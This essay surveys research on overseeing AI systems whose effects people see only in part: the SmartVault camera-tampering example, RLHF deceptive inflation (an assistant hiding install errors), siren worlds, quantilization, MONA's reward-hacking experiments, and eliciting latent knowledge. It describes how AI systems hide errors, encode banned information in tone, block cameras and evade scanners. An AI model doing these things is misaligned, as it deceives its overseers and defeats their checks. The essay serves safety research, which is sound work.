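Suppose that the system is considering two plans. Plan A keeps the diamond safe with probability 0.98, and plan B with probability 0.02. Each has a 99% chance of showing the diamond on camera, and the footage is just as likely to look any particular way under one plan as under the other. If $J(f)$ is the score that the judge gives to footage $f$, the plan's evaluation is

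$$\sum_f P(f \mid \text{plan})\, J(f).$$

Since $P(f \mid A) = P(f \mid B)$ for all footage, the two sums are equal whatever scoring rule the judge uses. A judge who gives 1 point for a visible diamond and 0 otherwise scores both plans at 0.99.

The judge could break the tie by guessing and might be right. But if we swapped the plans' labels, the judge would see the same predictions and make the same guess, which would now be wrong. No rule that uses only the footage picks the safer plan in both cases.

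Training the predictor on more footage would not help, because it already predicts the footage correctly. Being more suspicious would not help either, because a judge who knows that only one of the two plans is safe, but not which one, should give each a 50% chance of keeping the diamond safe. This estimate is reasonable, but it doesn't rank the plans. Choosing at random keeps the diamond safe half the time, while knowing which plan is A would raise that to 98%.

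The argument requires the footage to be the same under both plans. Clumsy tampering leaves traces that a careful judge could use, such as a flicker or a shadow in the wrong place. How often a capable optimizer would find plans without such traces depends on how hard it searches.

### Ratings from a partial view

Training on human ratings has the same weakness when raters see only part of what a system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed this mathematically for RLHF. In their model, a sequence of states $s$ has a true value $G(s)$, but the rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file. From this the rater forms a belief $B$ about what happened, and rates the observation by its average value under that belief:

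$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. It therefore trains the policy to maximize the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the true average $J$. For any policy $\pi$, the difference between them is

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi),$$

where $E^+$ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates what happened, and $E^-$ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it.

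Suppose the policy that looks best differs from the policy that is best in both apparent and true value. The policy that looks best then has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation* and the decrease in underestimation *overjustification*. They prove that at least one of them must occur in this situation if each state always produces the same observation.

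Their example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that installs a graphics driver and then, optionally, a programming toolkit. The driver is worth 1 point, and the toolkit adds 10 if the installation succeeds and costs 5 if it fails. The assistant can also suppress error messages. A suppressed failure leaves the same log as no attempt, and in this version it costs 6 points because the user dislikes hidden errors. Suppose that the installation succeeds half the time, and that a rater who sees no message about the toolkit thinks a hidden failure and no attempt equally likely. The formulas then give these averages:

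| After installing the driver | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install the toolkit and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install the toolkit and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF would teach the assistant to hide errors. With these numbers, showing errors would look better only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a log with no error messages meant a hidden failure.

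But too much suspicion leads to overjustification. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values that log at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF would teach the assistant to make attempts that usually fail, because the rater trusts what they reveal. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting with an advisor proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

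When Lang and colleagues trained small simulated agents on this task with simulated raters, the agents switched between hiding and showing errors exactly where the formula predicted. In the model, people average over complete histories of what might have happened, an assumption Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. They expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

### Modeling what the rater believes

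A learning system could correct for a rater's partial view if it knew what the rater believed. Lang and colleagues tested this by giving a learning system the simulated rater's exact beliefs in four cases where standard RLHF had failed. The system found the best policy in three of them, but they attributed one of those successes to luck.

In the fourth case, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has suppressed error messages. The learner can therefore infer only an average value for the two kinds of success from the ratings, and it can't rule out that people highly value success with the messages suppressed. No number of additional ratings of this kind would settle the question.

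Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a more realistic model in which people think in terms of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". The example comes from a 2017 experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped it. If the learner had accounted for the raters' beliefs, it could have inferred that people like grasping rather than a hand in front of a ball.

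Let $R_\omega$ be how much a person likes feature $\omega$. Let $\lambda_\omega(s)$ be how far the feature is really present in a history $s$, and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ how far the person believes it is present after observing $o$. The true value and the rating are then

$$G(s) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(s)\, R_\omega, \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega.$$

If the learner knows every $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$, each rating is a linear equation in the unknown $R_\omega$. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine $G$ completely if each possible history's true feature values are a weighted sum of feature values that people believe after some observation.

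In the SmartVault example, two features could be "the diamond is there" and "someone has tampered with the camera". If no footage makes the raters suspect tampering, the second feature's $\epsilon$ is always zero, and we can't learn from the ratings how much people would mind tampering. Adding some footage of obvious tampering could fix this.

The owner would then know that people want the real diamond, but still wouldn't know whether plan A or plan B keeps it in the vault. That requires $\lambda$ for each plan, which the predicted footage doesn't supply. A model of the rater's beliefs helps an overseer learn what people value, but the overseer needs another source for the hidden facts.

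A clip can also omit what happens after it ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. If a clip shows the car driving well along the cliff, a rater who assumes perfect driving will prefer the short road. But the trained car may drive worse than the car in the clip and go over the edge, and a rater who expected this would prefer the longer road.

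In a study with human participants, Dandekar and colleagues confirmed that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affect their preferences, and that simple interventions can change both. In their simulations, it was often a mistake for raters to assume that the agent would act perfectly. An overseer who judges short predictions has the same problem, because they have to guess what happens after each prediction ends.

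In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that someone has to specify the rater's possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for the open-ended tasks of language-model agents. They train a second model, the monitor, to read the agent's whole record, including steps the usual evaluation ignores. The monitor either accuses the agent of a particular deception or clears the agent of deception, and a fixed verifier checks the claim against the record.

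A correct accusation scores $+c$ and a correct clearance scores 0. False accusations and missed deceptions score $-c$. The monitor is trained to maximize this score, and the agent loses reward in proportion to it. Li and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the agent is honest and the monitor is right, under two main conditions: the penalty outweighs what the agent could gain by deception, and the verifier's average error on any input is below $c/2$. A correct report beats an incorrect one by at least $c$, so average errors below $c/2$ can't make the incorrect report score higher on average.

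In tests on small language models, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative. On a shopping task, it raised the rate of success without deception by up to 39.8% over the strongest alternative. It still worked when the monitor was less capable than the agent.

The monitor succeeds because the record contains evidence that the usual evaluation leaves out. In the SmartVault, the predicted footage is the only record of a plan that nobody has carried out, so a monitor would need more, such as the information the predictor uses internally to predict what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter* to answer questions from that information, but this has its own difficulties.

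### Rejecting plans that block the view

An overseer could try to avoid the problem by rejecting any plan that reduces what people can see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise definition that such a rule could use. An action interferes with a person's observations if another action would have the same effects and immediate reward but give the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if we could produce the second from the first by adding noise or removing detail, without knowing the true state.

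They then show that even an assistant that wants exactly what the person wants can have reasons to interfere. It may know something the person doesn't and be able to communicate it only by choosing what the person sees. It may withhold information to learn what the person prefers from the choice that follows. Or the person may make more mistakes when given complete information, so a simpler view leads to a better decision. The rule would therefore reject some good plans as well as bad ones.

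The rule's drawbacks depend on how the person and the assistant can interact. The second reason no longer applies if the person can tell the assistant what they prefer. Emmons and colleagues also prove that if interference is defined for the assistant's whole policy instead of for single actions, at least one optimal pair of strategies always avoids it. But this may require the person to communicate through an unnatural code.

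Knowing the assistant's policy also helps. A person who knows it and understands the environment can keep accurate probabilities even when the assistant interferes, although they will be less certain. In Lang and colleagues' model, the gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ disappears if the rater knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly. Colognese's overseer has at least detected the objective, so if that objective is to show a diamond on camera, the overseer has good reason to distrust the footage. But the overseer still can't tell from the footage which of two plans is safe.

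### More sensors, real tests and simpler plans

Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors, such as cameras that watch one another, but don't want safety to depend on them. A new sensor can distinguish plan A from plan B only if its readings would differ between them. A scale under the pedestal would reveal that the diamond was gone despite a doctored picture, but it wouldn't detect a fake diamond of the right weight.

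Extra sensors also help less when the system selects a plan for the sensor readings it will produce. If three sensors each have an independent 10% chance of missing a theft, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if the system chooses plans because all the sensors will show a diamond, their failures are no longer independent.

Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on this defense because it may stop working once systems can carry out sophisticated enough plans, and they want a method that works even in the worst case. They also think it is unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it while that system searches for plans that fool people.

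Closer attention helps when the footage contains a clue that a hurried judge would miss. For example, more careful viewers might have noticed that the robot hand was only in front of the ball. But if two plans have the same footage, judges can't tell them apart however carefully they watch.

A real test can provide the missing fact. Suppose that the owner tries one of the two plans without knowing which it is, and that a trustworthy inspector then finds the real diamond in the vault. The probability that it was plan A rises from 50% to

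$$\frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.02} = 98\%.$$

This is strong evidence, but if the owner tried plan B, the diamond is probably gone. Tests of this kind suit harms that are small or reversible. Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences of a chatbot's advice partly because exposing people to real consequences is costly and raises ethical problems.

The owner could try to avoid the loss by asking the predictor what an inspector would report. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a person inside the vault is one more sensor. In their worst case, the system incapacitates the inspector, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, and writes a reassuring report itself, which the predictor correctly predicts.

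The remaining reply is to use only plans that people can understand. If the owner understands each step and sees that none of them affects the camera or the diamond, she doesn't have to rely on the footage alone. Christiano and colleagues don't argue that this would fail, but they worry that systems that choose incomprehensible plans by their predicted results may be so effective that someone deploys them despite the risk.

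This is a prediction about competition, and a cautious overseer could still follow the rule. Understandable plans and good sensors may be enough for many tasks with today's systems. Christiano and colleagues set a higher standard because they expect a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to develop another.

### Misjudging an outcome in full view

Even a judge who sees every relevant fact can rate an outcome wrongly. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted mathematical proof, where a reader can see every line and still be unable to tell whether the proof is correct. In their notation, $\epsilon$ can differ from $\lambda$ even when people observe the whole history. A second camera pointed at the page would not help, but a more skilled reader or a reliable way of checking each step might.

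A plan can be too complex in the same way. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI systems building a factory so complicated that people can't tell whether it makes tiny drones meant to kill them. A judge with the complete blueprints could still miss the drones, because it would be hard to work out from the blueprints whether the factory makes weapons, even though the answer would be easy to understand.

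People's preferences raise a harder problem, because a plan can change them. Christiano and colleagues describe someone who watches a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer whose only goal is to increase the number of paperclips. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends their time making them. A judge could watch all five years and see a healthy person who changed their mind after long reflection. If the judge relies on that person's own opinion of the result, the judge will rate the plan as excellent.

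Christiano and colleagues would therefore have someone who doesn't live in the predicted world evaluate it, so that an optimizer can't improve the rating by making the inhabitants easy to please. The evaluator could be a person today or someone in another possible future. But the evaluator may have different values from everyone in the predicted world, and so may reject a change that its inhabitants had good reasons to make.

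It would also miss subtler manipulation, which an outside judge may not be able to tell from ordinary learning. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many futures that look equally good to the person now. In this case, the viewer has no strong preference about which advertisement to watch. If nearly all the possible ones lead to a future self who dislikes the paperclip plan, and only one leads to a self who loves it, the overseer can discount the exception without knowing how that advertisement works.

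They also give a case where this test fails. Suppose that people keep their judgment in normal air but go crazy in most other mixtures of gases, too slowly for an observer to notice. Normal air then looks like the exception among possible atmospheres, and the test favors the conclusions of people who have gone crazy. To avoid this, the system would have to recognize that human judgment is more reliable under the conditions to which people are adapted. Where it was unsure which conditions mattered, it would have to shield people from changes or introduce those changes slowly.

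## Searching for outcomes that look good

An overseer can use predicted outcomes to judge the one objective an optimizer already has, or to search through many candidates for the outcome that looks best. Searching may require a more reliable overseer. If the overseer mistakenly rates one outcome in a million as good, a single objective will almost never lead to such an outcome. But a search through ten million outcomes will probably find several, and will choose one of them if the overseer rates it above the outcomes that are actually good.

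Judging can easily turn into searching. Colognese's overseer judges one objective and shuts the system down if necessary. If developers then retrain the system and judge each new objective until they approve of one, they are running a search. The optimizer can also search. If it can predict what the overseer likes, it can compare thousands of plans and submit only the most appealing one. The overseer then sees a single outcome, but the optimizer has selected it for looking good.

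### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, explains why such a contest is dangerous. His argument doesn't need a faulty predictor or a doctored camera like the SmartVault's. The inspector may look anywhere in the predicted world, but can't look everywhere. The argument has five steps:

1. A future world is vast, and any inspection of it is much simpler than the world itself. The inspection includes the inspector's values, ways of looking around, follow-up questions and summary statistics.
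2. A malicious and very capable AI that designs worlds for approval could therefore make one that the inspector finds irresistible, and fill the parts that escape inspection with suffering. Armstrong calls this a *siren world*.
3. The malicious AI is not essential. If such a world is possible, a complete search through possible worlds will reach it without anyone having designed it.
4. Good worlds may still outnumber siren worlds, because a siren world needs both the suffering and the machinery to hide it.
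5. But a search for the best-looking world does not pick at random from the worlds that pass inspection. It favors a world that puts everything into making an impression, at the expense of whatever the inspector doesn't check. Armstrong calls this a *marketing world*.

A marketing world may be terrible only because making it good would have made it slightly less impressive, even if it hides nothing evil. Armstrong imagines two superintelligent systems competing for a high score from an outside observer. One looks after happy people and leaves them free. The other controls humanlike puppets that can display any feeling. He expects the system with puppets to win on any scale that both systems know, since free people do things other than show an observer how happy they are.

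Adding more checks doesn't remove the problem, just as adding more sensors to the SmartVault doesn't, because the search will favor worlds that pass every check.

A commenter on the post doubted that marketing worlds would arise without a malicious designer, because the things people value tend to occur together. Someone who asks for a fast, efficient car will get an aerodynamic one without mentioning aerodynamics, and making it brick-shaped would take extra work. A society that optimized for education, freedom and equality would probably also have little crime.

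Armstrong replied that these connections weaken as the optimizer gains control over how people look and behave, because it can then produce the appearance of freedom without the freedom. The commenter answered that people would ask for real liberty, which rules out secret control. Armstrong responded that someone would have to define liberty in code. This reply is less convincing than it was in 2014, because language models can apply words like "liberty" without a formal definition. But a language model can also misjudge liberty, and the search may find outcomes that it misjudges.

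### How the size of the search matters

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1 candidate in 100 is good, and 1 in a million is bad but looks better than any good one. All the others look worse than the good ones. A search draws $N$ candidates at random and picks the best-looking. The chance that it includes at least one deceptive candidate is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N.$$

| Candidates searched | At least one is good | At least one is deceptive | The chosen one is good |
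|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.01% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.999% | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.999% | 99.995% | 0.005% |

The search works best with about 920 candidates. If choosing a deceptive candidate is 100 times as bad as finding no good one, the best number falls to about 460.

Another commenter objected that a narrower search need not contain a better proportion of good worlds. If we divide all the candidates into small groups, each group has on average the same proportions as the whole. Armstrong answered that the danger depends on whether a deceptive world appears at all, because a single one will win. In the illustration, good candidates outnumber deceptive ones by 10,000 to 1 on average, whatever the size of the search. But a search of 1,000 candidates usually contains about ten good ones and no deceptive ones, while a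 search of ten million contains about ten deceptive ones.

The commenter found this clearer but still saw no reason why the best-looking world should be worse than other acceptable ones. If appearance and real value are unrelated among the worlds that pass, choosing the best-looking is no worse than choosing among them at random. A search of ten million candidates would then pick a deceptive one only about once in 10,000 searches.

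The argument depends on deceptive worlds looking *better* than good ones, but the illustration only assumes this. The optimizer's curse doesn't establish it, because with ordinary random errors the option with the highest estimate still tends to be better than average.

Someone else in the discussion offered a reason to believe the assumption. As a world approaches perfection, real improvements become harder to find, but exploiting a bias in the judge stays about as easy. Past some point, the easiest way to make the world look better is to exploit the bias. This is plausible for a very powerful search, but an overseer can't tell from this argument where that point is.

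Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate such a point in advance. They discuss training, which searches through possible models. Developers can't specify exactly what they want, and training doesn't produce a model that perfectly satisfies even the specified objective. They argue that under strong enough optimization, real value plausibly starts to fall as the measured score rises. They conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimize general-purpose AI.

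The limit is also hard to set without knowing the turning point. In the illustration, 920 is the best number only for the two proportions we assumed. If one candidate in a thousand were deceptive instead of one in a million, a search of 1,000 would include a deceptive one 63% of the time.

### Limited search and quantilization

Armstrong's remedy is to search less. One version chooses at random among all the worlds that the inspector would call acceptable, and another picks the best of a limited random sample. A commenter suggested taking the first acceptable candidate, which Armstrong thought better than sampling. If only good and deceptive candidates pass in the illustration, this takes about 100 tries on average, and the chance of ending up with a deceptive one is

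$$\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-2} + 10^{-6}} \approx 0.01\%.$$

The overseer doesn't have to choose a sample size, and a candidate gains nothing from looking better than it needs to.

Armstrong also suggested comparing only the futures that follow from a few real decisions. With 25 yes-or-no decisions there are $2^{25}$ futures, or about 33.6 million. He considers this few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them, although in the illustration 33.6 million random candidates would include about 34 deceptive ones. He thinks that futures based on important decisions are more likely than random ones to be acceptable, as long as none of the decisions leads to an AI that optimizes for passing the inspection.

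That condition is hard to check. One commenter imagined that a decision to buy stock in a small startup leads years later to an AI that wants only paperclips. This AI exists only if the inspector chooses its future, so it has a reason to make that future persuasive to anyone who inspects it. It might cover the Earth with billboards that argue for building it and explain how. Another commenter pointed out that AI systems with slightly wrong values could make such futures common. If so, even an overseer who judges a single objective could face a siren world, as long as the predicted future contains a capable enough AI.

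*Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, is a precise form of limited optimization. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation. A quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ (the top 1% if $q = 0.01$), keeping the actions' relative probabilities from the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action.

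The top fraction has a total probability of $q$ under the base distribution, so restricting the choice to it multiplies the probability of any action by at most $1/q$. Let $c(a) \geq 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does, including harm that nobody has thought of. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

If the base distribution is a random draw from the candidates in the illustration, setting $q = 0.01$ raises the chance of picking a deceptive candidate from one in a million to one in 10,000. The other candidates in the top 1% are all good. With $q = 10^{-6}$, the quantilizer always picks a deceptive candidate.

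The bound holds even if the overseer can't recognize the harm, but it is useful only if the base distribution is safe. Small risks also add up. If each of 1,000 separate choices has a one in 10,000 chance of being deceptive, the chance of at least one deceptive choice is 9.5%. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object that the right fraction and the right distribution are hard to set. The difficulty is greatest for the plans that would make a powerful optimizer useful, because a distribution based on what people do gives very little probability to plans that people would almost never think of.

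### Agents that aim at high evaluations

Limiting the search does not change the optimizer's goal. In 2022, Alex Turner argued against a family of designs in which one component, the actor, proposes plans to get the highest possible evaluation from another, the grader. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, Turner argued, the actor optimizes for high estimates instead of diamonds, so it looks for plans that the grader overrates.

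The actor can fool the grader without tampering with it. For example, if the standard were how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while, the actor would look for plans that would fool him, even though he is dead and it can't influence him.

Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing whatever the mother would *evaluate* as working hard, and so has a reason to learn how to fool her. Turner objects only to some uses of evaluation. Someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that feels best is using the feeling as a guide, rather than searching for the plan that would produce the strongest feeling. His objection also excludes evaluations used only as rewards during training, because an agent can learn from rewards without wanting them.

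Turner thinks better graders won't solve the problem. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and a single badly overrated plan can be enough to defeat the grader. He expects less trouble when the actor has only a few possible actions. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he thinks a smart actor will find some that fool the grader.

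The argument doesn't apply directly to Colognese's proposal, in which the optimizer has its own objective and the judge can only block it. It would apply if developers built the optimizer to make its predicted outcomes win approval. An optimizer that knew about the judge might also look for plans that pass, because it can't achieve its own objective if the overseer shuts it down.

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of MONA, agreed that an agent of this kind would find the grader's mistakes, but disagreed that the alternative is clearly safer. Someone has to instill the love of hard work in the child, and this could go wrong too. The child might come to love difficult challenges instead, enroll in increasingly hard courses and get worse grades. Similarly, an AI that developers reward for making diamonds might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, and eventually fill the universe with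 quartz.

Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, because an agent that cares about diamonds doesn't look for flaws in its own concept of a diamond, whereas the actor does look for flaws in the grader. Shah replied that if the agent has learned to value pictures of diamonds, it will pursue pictures as effectively as it would have pursued diamonds.

Shah also argued that a grader only has to be robust enough that the actor it grades can't exploit it. With a grader, people don't have to decide in advance what they want, because they can give a high rating to a plan that helps them work it out. He didn't think considering only two or three plans makes an agent safer unless we know how the agent came up with them. Something must have selected those plans, so a short list may be the result of a large search.

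The disagreement is about whether it is harder to build a grader that can withstand the optimizer or to give the optimizer values close enough to the intended ones. Shah was unsure which approach was more promising, though he leaned toward graders for cases where people don't yet know what they want. Neither side had an experiment that could settle the question.

### Training on forecasts instead of results

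Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept that the judge has blind spots and try to keep training from exploiting them. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for every reward that follows it. In state $s_i$, it favors the action $a_i$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right],$$

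where $r$ is the reward for one step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T$ is the last step. MONA instead favors the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later on.

Suppose a puzzling action leads to a large reward ten steps later. Ordinary training reinforces the action because of the result, whereas MONA reinforces it only if the overseer thought it was a good idea at the time. The agent can still learn long plans, but training favors only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

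MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the agent gets a high reward for undesired behavior through at least two steps, each necessary but not enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control future states or rewards when it chooses an action. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, for instance by making a rater believe that the step will turn out well. Turner's worry about actions that fool the judge therefore still applies within a single step.

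They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In the programming task, a language model first wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the first model learned to write simple tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

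In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and raising doubts about an English applicant with identical finances. The monitor rarely penalized this. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same. The MONA model scored about as high as possible without using nationality.

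The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world where the agent can tamper with a sensor. The agent should push one block into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects this. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can put both blocks into the hole and collect two rewards. Agents that optimized over a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. Random errors in the overseer's forecasts made the MONA agent less reliable. Giving it a somewhat longer horizon restored good performance without causing tampering, even when the errors were large.

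### Approval that depends on outcomes

MONA's protection disappears if the approval depends on what happens after the step. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and using the result as the approval. The model in training again learned to hide the nationality in its tone, which swayed the fixed copy's decision.

They describe several ways to produce approval. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves steps that would help. This rules out any plan the overseer couldn't complete. In a looser version, which their main experiments used, the overseer predicts how useful a step will be to the agent without seeing what the agent does next.

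The overseer could also delegate the forecast to a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market. But traders who noticed a hidden nationality might correctly predict a high reward without saying why, and the overseer would then approve the trick. If the agent finishes the task in a perfect simulator and the overseer rewards the simulated result, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

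A more accurate predictor can therefore make the approval less safe if training rewards the outcomes it shows. This puts MONA at odds with RLHS, in which Liang and colleagues improved a chatbot by having raters judge simulated consequences, though the two sets of results are compatible. Simulated consequences help when an answer sounds better than its result, but they can make things worse when the result looks better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues regard RLHS as a remedy for flattery, a one-step problem. For superhuman systems, they expect it to be safer to use forecasts and deal with one-step problems in other ways.

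### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent will almost by definition get less measured reward than one that optimizes over the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. A MONA agent would have had great difficulty learning this move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so failing to learn such a move would only make the agent play worse. When the reward is flawed, however, a move that people don't understand may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and they may not be able to tell which.

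The loss depends on how good the forecasts are. If the approval for each step equals the reward that an expert could expect to earn afterwards, perfect MONA training produces an agent that earns at least as much as the expert. With ideal forecasts, the agent would be optimal. MONA can therefore do better than imitation, but the proof assumes exact forecasts.

MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Developers would have to keep each step too small to do unacceptable damage, which becomes harder as systems grow more capable. MONA removes the incentive for tricks that span several steps, but it does not guarantee that the agent will never use one.

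In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for then-current systems and recommended better monitoring instead. But they warned against *training* on a monitor's verdicts with ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose developers train an agent to make money, the agent discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. Further training against the scanner may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't look like a better step to the overseer.

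The forecasts in Camera Dropbox came from a policy known to be good, sometimes with errors added. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to replace them with a learned judge. Heath first confirmed from the released data that, with a neural-network policy, the ordinary agent tampered in 91.5% of runs and the MONA agent in none. The MONA agent behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs.

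Heath then trained one model to predict whether a step belonged to intended behavior and another to predict whether it belonged to hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent trained this way never tampered, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the failures to too little training, since the agent had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to tamper, so the lack of tampering is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The method also needs examples of hacking to train on, which an overseer won't have for hacks nobody has recognized.

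## Training a predictor to report what it knows

When a safe plan and a theft lead to the same footage, an overseer can still look for a difference inside the predictor. A predictor that correctly forecasts doctored footage has to take the doctoring into account. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting it to report such facts honestly *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK).

### What the predictor has to represent

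Suppose a predictor makes two forecasts for the SmartVault. In the first, a thief walks in and takes the diamond, and the predicted footage shows an empty pedestal. In the second, the thief puts a screen with a picture of the room in front of the camera before taking the diamond, and the predicted footage shows a diamond. Both forecasts are correct. Since the screen changed the forecast, it must have affected the predictor's computation somewhere.

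This argument may not extend to the theft. The predictor has to represent the screen, but once the screen is up, it can forecast the footage without working out what happens to the diamond. An overseer might therefore get a good answer to "Does the camera show the real room?" and no answer to "Where is the diamond?" For the vault, the answer about the camera would be enough to reject the plan.

Christiano and colleagues look for clear cases of knowledge rather than defining it formally. In a clear case, the question is about something concrete, some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks the answer, and that feature improves the predictor's forecasts. If the predictor still gives an unambiguously wrong answer, they count this as a failure to report what it knows.

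"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" starts by giving the predictor a second output, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in plain language. People can't label the answers for plans they don't understand, so they label simpler cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any attempt at tampering is obvious. The hope is that a reporter trained on these cases will also answer honestly about the hard ones.

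### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Christiano and colleagues explore how this could fail by assuming that both the predictor and the people reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. Given the values of some variables, the net gives probabilities for the others.

The predictor's net might have one variable for each position in space, whose value is what is there. The predictor fills in the first part of the video and the vault's actions, infers the other variables, and then computes the second part of the video. The person's net is much smaller. One of its variables is the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

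Suppose the thief puts up the screen and takes the diamond, and we ask, "Is the diamond in the room?" A *direct translator* searches the predictor's variables for the positions that contain the diamond. Those positions are inside the thief's pack, so the translator sets the person's variable to "in a robber's pack" and answers no. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them. The video shows a diamond and a person can't interpret the actions, so the simulator sets the variable to "in the vault" and answers yes.

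We can write the two reporters side by side. Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, $v(z)$ the video it predicts and $a$ the actions. Let $T$ translate the predictor's state into values for the person's variables, let $I$ infer those values from the video and actions as a person would, and let $A_q$ read off the answer to question $q$. Then

$$R_{\text{translator}} = A_q\big(T(z)\big), \qquad R_{\text{simulator}} = A_q\big(I(v(z), a)\big).$$

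When a thief fails in full view of the camera, $T$ and $I$ give the same values. If all the training cases are like this, both reporters fit the labels perfectly, so the labels don't favor the honest one.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because people produce the labels by applying $I$. If they mislabel 100 of 10,000 cases in a predictable way, the simulator reproduces all 100 mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the translator loses points on those cases because it answers them correctly.

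### Harder training data

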